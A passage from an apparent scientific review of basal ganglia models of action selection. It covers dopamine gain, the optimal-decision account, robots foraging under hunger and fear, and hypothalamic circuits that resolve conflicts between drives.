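As *k* grows, E approaches the average of the bids in those channels, with a small correction for D2 activity, and no longer depends on how many there are. The six weak bids of 0.2 do not activate their subthalamic groups, so feeding's output stays at 0.04. Six extra bids of 0.4, each as strong as drinking's bid, raise it only to 0.08. Cutting the link from the external globus pallidus to the subthalamic nucleus raises feeding's output to 0.87 even with three channels, and no action goes ahead.

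The circuit separates close competitors less well. If feeding and drinking both have a salience of 0.6, both outputs settle at 0.12 and each action is about a quarter released. With feeding at 0.60 and drinking at 0.55, the outputs are 0.10 and 0.15, so feeding is 38% released and drinking 9%. These equations do not achieve the clean switching that Redgrave and colleagues wanted, because the difference between the outputs is almost the same as the difference in salience.

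In the model, most channels lose at any moment and losing raises a channel's output, so more output neurons should speed up than slow down when an animal acts. Prescott and colleagues found support for this in recordings by Gulley and others from the rat's substantia nigra pars reticulata. Among neurons whose firing changed with movement, 79% fired more than at rest and 21% fired less. In the model, such increases suppress losing actions. But the recordings do not show which neurons belonged to losing actions, or whether the rats were considering other actions at all.

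### Holding on to the current action

The output of the six equations depends only on the current bids, not on what the animal was just doing, so an animal that chose actions this way would dither between food and water.

Humphries and Gurney added the missing persistence in 2002 by connecting the model to two parts of the thalamus and to the cortex. The ventrolateral thalamus exchanges excitation with the motor cortex, and the output nuclei inhibit it. The thalamic reticular nucleus is a group of inhibitory neurons that receives excitation from the ventrolateral thalamus and inhibits it in return. With these additions, a selected action strengthens its own bid:

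1. The output neurons of the winning channel quieten and release its neurons in the ventrolateral thalamus.
2. Those neurons excite the part of the motor cortex that represents the action.
3. The cortex sends a stronger signal for that action back to the striatum and the subthalamic nucleus.
4. The stronger signal keeps the channel's output low.

The reticular nucleus suppresses competing actions because each of its channels inhibits the thalamic neurons of other channels more strongly than those of its own.

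Humphries and Gurney reported five improvements in *The role of intra-thalamic and thalamocortical circuits in action selection*. ModelDB, a public archive of neural models, summarises them in its entry *Basal ganglia-thalamocortical loop model of action selection*. The circuit could select actions of low salience and switch between actions over a wider range of saliences. The contrast between selected and rejected actions grew. A brief rise in a competitor's salience no longer interrupted the current action unless it was large, and the current action continued when a closely matched competitor appeared. The loop through the cortex made it possible to select low-salience actions, but the other four improvements depended on the reticular nucleus, so positive feedback alone was not enough to produce persistence in this model.

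*Selection of cortical dynamics for motor behaviour by the basal ganglia* (Mannella and Baldassarre, 2015) explains how feedback can also help with close competitors. Mannella and Baldassarre combined a selection mechanism like that of the 2001 model with a simulated motor cortex. The cortex feeds back to the striatum and the subthalamic nucleus, so a small lead can grow over time.

In their 2024 simulations, Prescott and colleagues measured how strongly the version with thalamic feedback kept to an action it had already selected. They held one channel's salience fixed and raised a second channel's in small steps until the second won. In the most extreme case, the second channel needed 176% of the first one's salience. At that setting, an animal feeding with a salience of 0.5 would ignore thirst until the salience of thirst reached 0.88. Thirst slightly more salient than feeding would not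 interrupt the meal, but a sudden threat could be salient enough to do so.

The amount of persistence depended on the salience of the current action and on the dopamine level, because both affect how fully the circuit releases the winning action and therefore how much feedback that action gets.

### Steady dopamine as a gain

Dopamine neurons fire at a slow, steady rate between bursts, which probably serve as a teaching signal. The 2001 model includes only the steady level. It treats dopamine as a gain, a number that multiplies the signals reaching the striatum. The gain is 1 + λ for D1 neurons and 1 − λ for D2 neurons, so more dopamine makes D1 neurons respond more strongly to the same bid and D2 neurons less strongly.

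Both changes lower the output of a channel that is making a bid, because they strengthen the direct pathway and weaken the indirect one. The table shows the outputs that the six equations give for the original saliences at three dopamine levels. An action starts to be released when its output falls below about 0.17.

| Dopamine (λ) | Feeding (0.6) | Drinking (0.4) | Escape (0.1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
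| 0 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.52 | Nothing goes ahead |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.48 | Feeding goes ahead |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.41 | Feeding and drinking both go ahead |

Simulated dopamine determines how easily the circuit selects an action, without changing which bid is strongest. With no dopamine, even the strongest bid cannot lower the output for its action below the resting level. When there is a lot of dopamine, the circuit releases two actions that the animal cannot perform together.

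Prescott and colleagues tested this in much more detail, with the thalamic feedback included, by running 500,000 competitions between two active channels. These covered the full range of saliences at levels of λ from 0 to 0.5. When λ was below 0.01, the model selected nothing. Between 0.04 and 0.15, it mostly released actions only in part. The share of clean selections, with one action fully selected and all others blocked, peaked at a λ of about 0.22. At higher levels the model increasingly failed to block losing actions, and from 0.25 upwards it sometimes fully selected two actions at once.

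The circuit did not select cleanly between strong, evenly matched bids at any dopamine level, so the added feedback reduces the difficulty with close competitors but does not remove it. An animal might face such a conflict when a predator is beside the only waterhole. Prescott and colleagues (2006) note that animals in strong conflict sometimes alternate between two behaviours or mix them, so the failure may be realistic even though it makes the circuit a worse selector.

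At low dopamine, the simulated circuit selected cleanly only when one bid was strong and had little competition. Similarly, some animals with damaged dopamine systems hardly move but swim normally when experimenters plunge them into icy water. In the model's terms, the icy water produces a very salient bid that overcomes the low gain. However, icy water also arouses the whole nervous system, and the swimming might come from brainstem circuits that need little help from the basal ganglia.

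### The circuit as a statistical test

The 2001 model shows that the wiring can select an action, but it does not explain why the wiring has this particular form. In *The Basal Ganglia and Cortex Implement Optimal Decision Making Between Alternative Actions*, Bogacz and Gurney (2007) argued that the circuit has this form because it carries out a statistical test for choosing quickly between uncertain alternatives.

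The problem comes from experiments in which an animal watches a field of moving dots and shows their overall direction with an eye movement. Sensory neurons tuned to each direction fire irregularly, so the most active group at any instant may not be the one tuned to the true direction. Neurons in the cortex appear to add up this evidence over time, and the brain has to decide when it has enough to choose a direction.

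In the race model, the circuit picks an action as soon as the total evidence for it reaches a fixed level, however close the other totals are. With two alternatives, it is better to act when the difference between the totals is large enough. This rule is called the sequential probability ratio test, and no other rule with the same error rate is faster on average. The multihypothesis version extends the test to more alternatives by calculating the probability that each one is correct, given the evidence so far, and acting when one probability is high enough. Its speed approaches the maximum possible as the permitted error rate approaches zero.

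Bogacz and Gurney matched this test to the output of the basal ganglia with the formula

OUTᵢ = −yᵢ + ln Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

Here yᵢ, called the salience of alternative *i*, is the accumulated evidence for that alternative multiplied by a constant. Σⱼ is a sum over all the alternatives, exp is the exponential function and ln is the natural logarithm. The output equals minus the logarithm of the probability that alternative *i* is correct, so a low output means a high probability. An action goes ahead when its output falls below a threshold, as in disinhibition.

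Suppose the saliences of three alternatives are 2, 1 and 0. The logarithm of the sum of their exponentials is 2.41. Subtracting each salience from this gives outputs of 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, which correspond to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a fourth alternative arrives with a salience of 2, the first one's output rises to 0.92 and its probability falls to 0.40. The evidence for the first alternative has not changed, but it now has an equally good competitor, so the circuit should wait for more evidence.

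The first term of the formula corresponds to the inhibition from striatal D1 neurons. The second is the same for every channel, like the diffuse excitation from the subthalamic nucleus. To produce the logarithm of the sum, Bogacz and Gurney needed two assumptions about how neurons respond to their inputs. Writing T for the total activity of the subthalamic nucleus, these were:

- STNᵢ = exp(yᵢ − GPeᵢ)
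- GPeᵢ = T − ln T

Substituting the second equation into the first gives STNᵢ = T × exp(−T) × exp(yᵢ). Summing over all channels makes the left side T, and cancelling T from both sides leaves exp(T) = Σⱼ exp(yⱼ). Total subthalamic activity, T, therefore equals ln Σⱼ exp(yⱼ), the second term of the formula. As in the 2001 model, the loop with the external globus pallidus keeps the excitation from growing in proportion to the bids.

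The two assumptions can be tested because they predict how individual cells respond to input. The firing rate of subthalamic neurons should rise exponentially with their input, which is unusual for neurons and differs from the straight-line relationship assumed in the 2001 model. Bogacz and Gurney fitted exponential curves to recordings of subthalamic neurons from two published studies, using firing rates below 135 spikes a second, and the curves matched the data well. When there are many alternatives, neurons in the external globus pallidus should respond almost linearly, and earlier recordings supported this too.

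This is better evidence than a simulation alone, because the predictions came from the statistics and the anatomy, not from the recordings. Still, the experimenters injected current into the cells, which differs from the input they receive in a behaving animal. A good exponential fit also shows only that the neurons could contribute to this calculation.

In simulations with error rates held at 1%, the test was faster than the race model for every number of alternatives that Bogacz and Gurney tried. It was also faster than a model by Usher and McClelland in which the alternatives inhibit each other, though only slightly when there were two alternatives. Even when Bogacz and Gurney replaced the exact pallidal equation with a straight line, the test took 607 milliseconds to decide between ten alternatives, compared with 628 for mutual inhibition and 676 for the race model. Adjusting two settings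 reduced the test's time to 545 milliseconds.

They also let the alternatives compete in the cortex before their signals reached the basal ganglia, and decisions took just as long, because the formula depends only on the differences between saliences. If competition in the cortex lowers every salience by the same amount, the outputs do not change. Finding such competition would therefore not rule out a selector in the basal ganglia.

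The test is harder to apply to drives. Bogacz and Gurney considered well-practised tasks in which one answer is correct and the evidence about it is noisy. A hungry and thirsty animal may be certain of both needs, and neither feeding nor drinking is correct in the way that leftward motion is. The formula would still give the stronger bid the lower output, but the result would be a probability only if the bids were evidence about which action would serve the animal best.

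### What has changed since 2001

Researchers have since found connections that the 2001 model lacks. One runs from the external globus pallidus back to the striatum, through cells called arkypallidal neurons. There were only hints of this connection when Gurney and his co-authors were building the model, and Humphries and Gurney note that later versions include it. *Rethinking the external globus pallidus* describes the nucleus as a central hub that passes control signals in both directions. In the 2001 model, the nucleus relays signals from the striatum to the output nuclei and also regulates the subthalamic nucleus, but it cannot influence the striatum.

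The striatum has also turned out to be more complicated. Besides its projection neurons, it contains interneurons, whose fibres stay within the striatum. Researchers knew of three types in the late 1990s and have since found at least three more. The projection neurons also connect to one another. In their 1998 description, Gurney and colleagues included some mutual inhibition in the striatum to sharpen the contrast between strong and weak bids. The model's six equations leave it out, and the model can still select an action. It therefore leaves open whether these local connections sharpen the competition or do something unrelated to choosing between actions.

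Other changes have tested whether the results depend on the model's simplicity. Humphries and Gurney's group built a version with hundreds of separately firing neurons in each nucleus that could still select actions. The group also used the model to control a mobile robot, where the actions it selected had to produce useful behaviour. Chris Eliasmith and colleagues used a version in Spaun, a simulated brain of 2.5 million neurons that performs several cognitive tasks. They had to add learning to the connections from the cortex to the striatum so that Spaun could associate different actions with the same situation in different tasks.

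In 2021, Humphries and Gurney wrote that the model had been flawed from the start and that the proper test was whether it had been useful. It did well by that standard, since other researchers built on it directly for twenty years, which they consider rare for a model of a brain circuit. But Gurney was assessing his own work, and a model can be useful even if animals don't select actions this way. The simulations show that a circuit wired like the basal ganglia can choose between competing bids. Its inputs would look much the same if the hypothalamus had already chosen between hunger and thirst and passed on only the chosen drive.

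## Robots controlled by the basal ganglia model

In the simulations described so far, the modellers chose the saliences. A robot has to calculate them from noisy sensors, and its actions change what it senses next. Mistakes such as closing its gripper on empty air are also easy to see. Researchers in Sheffield, Paris and Veracruz have used the circuit to control robots with more than one drive.

### A robot with hunger and fear

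In 2006 Prescott and colleagues connected the model, including the feedback through the thalamus, to a Khepera, a wheeled robot 6 cm across with a gripper arm. They based its task on the behaviour of hungry rats in an unfamiliar arena. These rats keep to the walls and corners at first, and later fetch food pellets from the centre and carry them to a nest corner to eat. The robot's arena was 55 cm square. Four small cylinders represented food, and lamps in two corners marked nests.

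The robot had five behaviours, each with its own channel: seeking a wall, following a wall, seeking a cylinder, picking up a cylinder, and putting it down in a nest. Its two drives, fear and hunger, depended mostly on time. Fear started at 1 and declined steadily. Hunger started at 0.2 and rose steadily, but fell to zero when the robot put a cylinder down in a nest.

About seven times a second, the robot calculated the salience of each behaviour by adding up its drives and sensor readings, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Two of the formulas were:

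- follow wall = 0.21 × fear + 0.12 × wall + 0.14 × gripper + 0.25
- seek cylinder = 0.45 × hunger − 0.06 × fear − 0.12 × cylinder − 0.12 × gripper

Here wall, cylinder and gripper equal 1 if the robot detects a wall, a cylinder or an object in its gripper, respectively, and −1 otherwise. The robot also briefly raised the salience of wall-following whenever it was losing contact with the wall. The table shows the values the formulas give, without that boost, at three moments before the robot has found a cylinder.

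| Moment | Seek wall | Follow wall | Seek cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, in the open | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| After 3 seconds, beside a wall | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| After 52 seconds, beside a wall | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The robot should therefore head for a wall, follow it for a while and then leave to look for food. It did so in the trial that Prescott and colleagues describe most fully. The bid for seeking a cylinder overtakes the bid for following the wall after about 30 seconds according to the formulas, when hunger reaches a little under 60% of fear. The robot left the wall only after 52 seconds, when the bid for seeking a cylinder was about a third higher. The feedback through the thalamus and the boosts to wall-following both helped delay the switch.

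The robot's circuit compares behaviours, and hunger and fear have no channels of their own. The weights determine how much hunger it takes to outweigh a given amount of fear. Doubling the weight of fear in the formula for wall-following would move the crossing point from about 30 seconds to 56. Prescott and colleagues picked the weights by hand to make the competitions close, then adjusted them while watching the robot until it behaved sensibly, so the common currency for hunger and fear came from the robot's designers.

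With these weights, the circuit selected one behaviour cleanly on 84.4% of time steps over five five-minute trials. It released behaviours only partially on 9.7% of steps and selected nothing on 5.9%. On 10.1% of steps, the robot continued a behaviour even though another had a higher salience. It put down a cylinder, the last stage of foraging, an average of three times per trial, and it stayed still when both drives were low.

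Prescott and colleagues called this an "existence proof" that the basal ganglia can work as a selection mechanism in a physical device. It shows that the circuit is sufficient for a task of this kind, but not that rats select actions this way. A different mechanism given the same five bids might let the robot forage just as well, and the 2006 experiments did not test one.

The robot also produced orderly sequences without planning them. It usually found a cylinder, picked it up, found a wall, followed it and put the cylinder down in a nest, but its program did not list those steps in order. Each behaviour changed what the robot sensed, which changed the bids. If it failed to grip the cylinder, it went back to looking for one. Prescott and colleagues compare this with a toad, which typically turns towards its prey, approaches, fixes its gaze and snaps, but skips the approach if the prey is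 already close. A single level of competition can produce an orderly sequence, so such sequences are weak evidence for the hierarchy of selection that Redgrave and colleagues proposed.

### When every bid is strong

The robot needed help to finish picking up a cylinder. It had to back away to make room for its arm, and its sensors, which reached only 2.5 cm, could then no longer detect the cylinder. In a trial like the one above, at 75 seconds, losing the cylinder would cut the salience of picking up to about 0.24, while the salience of seeking a cylinder would be about 0.63. Without help, the robot would abandon each cylinder just as it was about to grasp it.

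Prescott and colleagues solved this with a "busy signal", which added 0.78 to the salience of picking up until the robot had finished. They suggest that the side branches of motor fibres entering the striatum might carry a similar signal in animals, which would give those branches a second use besides signalling new bids. This hypothesis came from building the robot and was not tested on it. The robot's behaviour shows that feedback through the thalamus did not make picking up persist long enough.

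In another experiment, Prescott and colleagues added 0.4 to every salience at every step. This left the order of the bids unchanged, so a plain winner-take-all rule would have made the same choice in the same situation. But the robot did not complete a single foraging sequence in five two-minute trials. It found cylinders but switched back and forth between seeking them and trying to pick them up, doing each about 14 times per trial.

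The breakdown had several steps:

1. When the cylinder disappeared from view, the bid for seeking one rose, and the circuit partly released that behaviour as well as picking up.
2. The partly released channel became more active in the thalamic reticular nucleus, which inhibited the thalamic neurons of the winning channel.
3. The winning channel lost its feedback, which also stopped the internal clock that timed the pick-up movement.
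4. With the clock stopped, the busy signal ended, and the salience of picking up collapsed.
5. The robot went back to seeking a cylinder, found the same one and started again.

Animals in severe conflict can behave in a similar way, but the robot's failure depended on how its designers had connected the clock and the busy signal to the thalamus, which they describe as engineering, not a copy of any neural circuit. The experiment is better evidence that the robot foraged well partly because its hand-set weights kept its saliences in the range where the circuit selects cleanly. The average winning salience was 0.475 in the original trials and 0.935 after the increase.

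The designers also had to weaken the circuit's connections from the thalamic reticular nucleus, because the original ones made the model unstable with three or more active channels. Because the robot was slow, they let the model settle completely at each step before using its output. The trials therefore provide little evidence about whether the circuit could choose quickly enough while its activity was still changing.

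### A survival task against winner-take-all

Girard, Cuzin and colleagues (2003), in *A basal ganglia inspired model of action selection*, compared the circuit with another selector. They built a Lego robot that had to keep itself supplied with energy in an arena of 2 by 1.6 metres. It could take in and store food on dark tiles, but could digest that food into energy only on bright tiles, so it had two needs that it could not meet in the same place. It "died" if its energy reached zero, which would take less than nine minutes if it never fed.

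The robot could wander, avoid obstacles, take in food or digest it. The main term in the salience of taking in food was

3 × darkness of the floor × (1 − stored food)

so the bid was strong only on a dark tile with the store running low. Girard and colleagues multiplied the two factors because adding them could be fatal. A robot with a full store might start taking in food anyway, and the feedback would then keep that behaviour going while its energy ran out.

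In the other version of the robot, a winner-take-all rule always chose the behaviour with the highest salience. Both versions survived for more than an hour in every run, but a typical spell of taking in food lasted almost twice as long with the basal ganglia model. The winner-take-all robot tended to stop early, because eating lowered its hunger until wandering had the higher salience, and it made up for this by feeding more often.

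Longer spells brought little benefit until Girard and colleagues gave the robots a fifth option, resting, which used energy at half the normal rate. The table gives median results, with the store and energy supply as fractions of the maximum.

| | Model, no resting | Winner-take-all, no resting | Model, with resting | Winner-take-all, with resting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored food | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
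| Usable energy | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Food taken in per second (thousandths of a full store) | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

When the robots could rest, the one running the model kept a fuller store than the winner-take-all robot while taking in about a fifth less food. Its rests also lasted more than three times as long. The winner-take-all robot had slightly more usable energy but had to work harder to get it.

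Girard and colleagues also tested dithering. They put a hungry robot on a dark tile and gave it a competing urge to groom, which did not replenish its energy. The winner-take-all robot alternated rapidly between feeding and grooming. With the basal ganglia model, the designers could lengthen each spell of feeding or grooming by increasing the weight of the feedback. A robot in a dangerous place might do better with short spells, so being able to adjust their length matters more than persistence itself. But Girard and colleagues tuned the feedback by hand rather than having the robot adjust it.

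The feedback also had an unplanned benefit. The dark and bright tiles changed shade gradually towards their centres. As the robot rolled onto one, the feedback began to strengthen the bid for feeding or digesting before that bid was strong enough to win. The robot then reacted sooner and usually stopped nearer the centre, whereas the winner-take-all robot often overshot.

These results favour persistence more than they favour this particular circuit, because the winner-take-all robot had no persistence. Girard and colleagues accept that a simple feedback loop could provide it, but argue that such a robot would need something like the model's control pathway to keep the feedback under control. They did not build one to test this. The comparison was also less even than it looks. They say that the two versions calculated salience in the same way apart from the feedback, but the weights they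 list differ in other ways. For instance, hunger and lack of energy added more to the salience of wandering in the robot running the model. Resting had the largest feedback weight of any behaviour, so the long rests partly reflect a number that the designers chose.

This robot found its tiles only by wandering at random. A real animal remembers where food is, so its choice of what to do is connected to its choice of where to go. Girard and colleagues planned to combine these choices in Psikharpax, an artificial rat with separate mechanisms for navigation and action selection. To link the mechanisms, they intended to model the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum that may combine information about places, movements and motivation.

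### Too little or too much simulated dopamine

Prescott and colleagues (2024) tested 18 values of λ, the dopamine setting in the Khepera robot's model, in two-minute trials. To succeed, the robot had to find and follow a wall while it was fearful and later put a cylinder down in a nest.

The robot succeeded in all 30 trials with λ between 0.20 and 0.28. It failed in every trial at 0.12 or below and at 0.46. Most values in between gave mixed results, though all five trials at 0.37 succeeded. At intermediate dopamine, 89–95% of the robot's selections were clean, compared with 73–81% when the researchers tested the model on its own with every combination of two saliences. The robot seldom faced two very strong bids at once, which is the situation the circuit handles worst.

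The robot slowed down when its simulated dopamine level (λ) was too low. At a λ of 0.12 or less, it moved at no more than three-quarters of its usual speed, and at 0.03 it stood still for an average of 38 seconds per trial, although its drives were strong enough to make it move. It slowed down because its designers had multiplied each behaviour's motor commands by the degree to which the circuit released that behaviour, so a half-released behaviour ran at half strength. The same signal therefore determined both which behaviour won and how vigorously the robot performed it.

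Low dopamine also caused what Prescott and colleagues call "behavioral traps", in which the robot repeats a useless behaviour and cannot stop. In 80% of trials at a dopamine level of 0.12 and half of those at 0.15, the circuit stopped selecting the pick-up behaviour before the robot had raised its arm again. The robot then detected its lowered arm as an obstacle and circled slowly until the trial ended.

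With too much dopamine, the robot got stuck in a different way. The circuit failed to block the losing behaviours, and their commands mixed with the winner's. The robot missed the cylinder, looked for another, found the same one and missed again. Strong bids had produced the same futile cycle in 2006.

Prescott and colleagues then repeated all 90 original trials with a filter that let only the winning behaviour reach the motors. At λ of 0.31 and above, the filtered robot took an average of 45.4 seconds to switch from following the wall to looking for food, compared with 31.7 seconds for the unfiltered robot. The circuit was the same in both, so the difference came from the robot's movements. Without the filter, a little of the command for seeking a cylinder reached the motors and pushed the robot off course, so it lost contact with the wall and the salience of wall-following dropped. At the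 two highest levels of λ where the unfiltered robot still succeeded, it went through 21.3 spells of behaviour before finishing its first foraging sequence, compared with 9.2 for the filtered robot. A simulation without a body could not have shown this effect, because its saliences do not depend on where a robot goes.

The strength of the drives also mattered. At a λ of 0.15, the robot succeeded when it took longer to find a cylinder, because by then it was hungrier and the stronger bid made up for the low dopamine. At 0.40 and 0.43, successful robots found a cylinder sooner, after an average of 37 seconds. Unsuccessful ones took 63 seconds, by which time hunger had raised several bids at once.

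Some of this behavior resembles that of animals. Rats with depleted dopamine leave food pellets half eaten, and drugs that boost dopamine make animals start more actions and spend less time on each. A single mechanism in the robot might explain both effects. However, the robot's hunger and fear did not depend on dopamine, so it could not be used to test whether a dopamine drug also changes how hungry an animal is. Prescott and colleagues suggest replacing these simple drives with better models. In an earlier simulation, Prescott and a co-author had used a model of the hypothalamus that handles hunger and satiety and regulates the dopamine neurons.

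### Reflexes against a learned network

All these robots chose between behaviours that people had designed. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), a co-author of the 2006 and 2024 studies, made one of the competitors a neural network that had evolved its own behaviour. He described this work in an October preprint, *The value of information and the emergence of communication*. His September preprint, *Walking and chewing gum*, had presented EASA, an open version of the robot model, which controls a simulated Khepera with realistic contact between objects.

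Montes-Gonzalez also tested EASA on its own, giving two channels equal bids with added noise and counting how often the selected channel changed. EASA switched twice in 1,000 steps, while a rule that took the larger bid switched 500 times. That rule is a weak baseline, however. If the noise is independent from one step to the next, a rule without memory will change its choice about half the time, so almost any rule with some persistence would switch less often.

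In the main experiment, which was harder, two simulated e-pucks, small wheeled robots, had to find a circular patch of food in an arena one metre square. Each could detect the food only when on top of it. A robot could also send its partner a signal with no content, and the partner could tell which direction it came from. The score was the fraction of each one-minute episode that the robots spent on the food. Each robot had a fear level that declined and a hunger level that rose until it fed.

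In one condition, the network controlled the robot alone. In the others, it competed with two built-in reflexes, one for exploring and one for avoiding obstacles, for control through EASA. The salience of each channel was a weighted sum of fear, hunger, an obstacle detector and a bid that the network produced for itself. Montes-Gonzalez either set the weights by hand or let them evolve together with the network over 150 generations. He then tested the best controller from each run in 100 new episodes.

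| Controller | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 3 | 0.587 |
| EASA, evolved weights | 3 | 0.362 |
| EASA, hand-set weights and a third reflex that stops the robot on food | 1 | 0.336 |
| EASA, hand-set weights | 1 | 0.257 |

The network did much better without competitors (0.587 versus 0.362), a difference of 13.5 more seconds on the food per robot in each minute. The three runs in each of those conditions gave very similar scores, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

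Montes-Gonzalez concluded that the reflexes did more harm by taking control for about a third of the time, mostly away from the food, and disrupting the network's way of searching than by making robots leave the food. The avoidance reflex did treat the other robot as an obstacle just when both should have been on the food, but with hand-set weights, avoidance came before only 5 of the 46 occasions on which a robot left the food.

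When the weights could evolve, they changed in the same direction in all three runs.

| Weight | Set by hand | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an obstacle on the avoidance bid | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Effect of an obstacle on the network's bid | −0.3 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| Effect of hunger on the exploration bid | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.19 | 0.13 |

Evolution gave the network more influence by weakening the avoidance reflex, letting the network keep control near obstacles and making hunger less likely to trigger random exploration. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that weights which look sensible to a designer can be wrong for the task.

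The basal ganglia circuit was less clearly at fault. Montes-Gonzalez did not run the same reflexes and network with a different selector, so the reflexes may have been the whole problem. His version also blocked losing behaviours less strictly. In the 2006 robot, a channel stayed blocked unless its output fell below the resting level of 0.169. In the 2026 version, a channel could send commands to the wheels whenever its output was below 0.4, and the robot added up the commands from every channel that passed. A losing reflex could therefore have interfered with the network more easily, though he did not test this.

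The study has other limits, most of which Montes-Gonzalez states himself. It was done entirely in simulation, with one task, one type of network and one evolutionary method. The main conditions had three runs each and the hand-set versions only one. The paper is a single-author preprint, though its code is public. Montes-Gonzalez suggests that the basal ganglia might work better when selecting among several learned behaviours than when choosing between one learned behaviour and fixed reflexes. That would be closer to the arrangement in mammals, where the cortex supplies many of the candidate behaviours, but he has not yet built such a robot.

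## The view that drives settle their conflicts before the basal ganglia

In the Khepera robot, hunger and fear affected the simulated basal ganglia only through formulas the designers wrote. An animal's brain has to determine itself how much each need should count, and much of this happens in the hypothalamus and brainstem. According to a rival to the selector theory, these regions also determine which drive prevails. On this view, hunger, for example, already prevails over thirst by the time signals reach the striatum, and the basal ganglia only help the animal act on its hunger.

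In a milder version, drives weaken one another without fully suppressing one another, so the basal ganglia would still receive several bids, but at altered strengths. This is compatible with the selector theory, because Redgrave and colleagues expected salience to depend on internal needs. The two accounts conflict only if the losing drive sends no effective bid, or if the choice between drives is unaffected when the basal ganglia cannot contribute to it.

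### Neurons that signal hunger

Some neurons in the hypothalamus respond to glucose, digestive hormones and hormones that indicate how much energy the body has stored, as Gribkova and colleagues summarise. The best-known hunger neurons are the AgRP neurons, named after agouti-related peptide, a signalling molecule they release. The review *What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa?* reports that animals eat when experimenters activate these neurons and almost stop eating when experimenters destroy or silence them. Activating them also makes animals perform learned actions to get food. If no food is available, the neurons' activity is unpleasant for the animal.

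Experimenters control such neurons by giving them a gene for a protein that responds to light (optogenetics) or to a drug (chemogenetics). This lets the experimenters make a well-fed mouse behave as though it were hungry, which separates the effect of the neurons from the other effects of starvation.

### Hunger against thirst, fear and company

Burnett, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger-driven motivational state competition*, used AgRP neurons to study how hunger competes with other drives. They found that hunger could override thirst, anxiety and interest in other mice. In a 2019 follow-up, *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, Burnett and others found that mice spent less time on social contact and more on feeding as they became hungrier. Stimulating AgRP neurons in fed mice caused the same shift.

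*AGRP neurons modulate fasting-induced anxiolytic effects* examines anxiety more closely. Its tests included the elevated plus-maze, a raised cross with two walled arms and two open arms that anxious mice avoid. Mice fasted for 24 hours showed less anxiety than mice fasted for 12 hours or not at all. Activating AgRP neurons reduced anxiety in fed mice, and silencing them weakened the effect of fasting. But a hungry mouse might venture onto the open arms to look for food even if it is as afraid as before.

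The hypothalamus also seems to be involved when danger interrupts feeding. De Araujo Salgado, Li and colleagues studied animals seeking food under threat from a predator, and linked the switch between feeding and self-protection to hypothalamic networks (*Toggling between food-seeking and self-preservation behaviors via hypothalamic response networks*).

These experiments show that hypothalamic activity can change which drive prevails, but they do not show where the drives compete. Stimulating AgRP neurons may strengthen the signal for feeding so much that the basal ganglia select it. Similarly, raising the Khepera robot's hunger would have made it leave the wall sooner, even though its simulated basal ganglia made the selection.

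Better evidence for the rival view comes from circuits in which one drive weakens the input to another. Bodas, Demirci and colleagues (2026), in *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict*, made fruit flies cross an electrified barrier to reach food. Starved flies tolerated the shock better than fed ones, but only if they could smell food. The researchers traced this to cells that combine a hunger signal with the smell of food and suppress neurons that respond to shock. In a starved fly that smells food, the shock therefore causes less activity in those neurons, and hunger competes with a weaker avoidance signal.

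### Hunger and pain

A similar arrangement links hunger and pain in mice. *A Neural Circuit for the Suppression of Pain by a Competing Need State* (Alhadeff, Su and colleagues, 2018) reports that hunger reduced the animals' responses to inflammatory pain, the lasting kind that follows an injury, but not their immediate reactions to a painful stimulus. Activating AgRP neurons had the same effect.

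AgRP neurons send axons to several parts of the brain, and the researchers tested these branches separately. The branch to the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem relay for pain signals, blocked the response to inflammatory pain as effectively as hunger or painkillers did. It does this by releasing neuropeptide Y, which acts on neurons there. Acute pain, in turn, suppresses the AgRP neurons. A mouse can therefore still look for food despite an old injury, though a new one can interrupt its search.

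Hunger may reduce pain in people too. Wright, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Heightened eating drive and visual food stimuli attenuate central nociceptive processing*, gave 14 volunteers painful laser pulses after an overnight fast and again after a large breakfast. The volunteers initially rated the pain lower when they were hungry, but the difference was temporary. The pulses caused acute pain, which hunger did not affect in the mice, but the mouse result concerns immediate reactions rather than ratings of how the pain felt.

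A 2025 successor to the Alhadeff study, *A parabrachial hub for need-state control of enduring pain*, identified a set of parabrachial neurons whose activity rises during chronic pain and predicts how mice cope with it. Circuits that respond to threats to survival can adjust this activity. The neurons carry a receptor for neuropeptide Y and, according to Neuroscience News, are scattered among many other cell types. The researcher Nicholas Betley thinks this scattering may allow the brain to dampen different kinds of pain across several circuits.

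Pain can also reduce feeding through a circuit separate from the one for danger. In *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, Phua, Tan and colleagues (2021) studied parabrachial neurons that project to the lateral hypothalamus. Activating them made mice eat less often and work less hard for food. These neurons differ from those that signal danger to the amygdala.

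In these cases one drive acts on another outside the basal ganglia, as the rival view requires. If hunger can block the response to inflammatory pain as well as a painkiller does, the basal ganglia may have little of that response left to reject. But hunger and pain are a special case because the brain can dampen a pain signal at a relay, so the results do not show that conflicts between hunger and thirst are resolved in the same way.

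### A threshold for escape

Some decisions to flee may not involve a comparison with other drives. In *A synaptic threshold mechanism for computing escape decisions*, Evans, Stempel and colleagues (2018) exposed mice exploring near a shelter to threatening stimuli of varying strength. Stronger threats produced more escape, as though a mouse fled once the threat passed a certain level.

Evans and colleagues traced this threshold to a midbrain connection from the medial part of the superior colliculus to the dorsal periaqueductal grey, a region that helps produce defensive behaviour. They found that the connection is weak and unreliable, yet mice cannot escape normally without it. A little activity in the colliculus usually fails to activate the periaqueductal neurons. When the colliculus is very active, repeated signals have a growing effect and its neurons keep exciting one another. This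 eventually activates the periaqueductal neurons, and the mouse runs. Their activity also affects how vigorously it runs.

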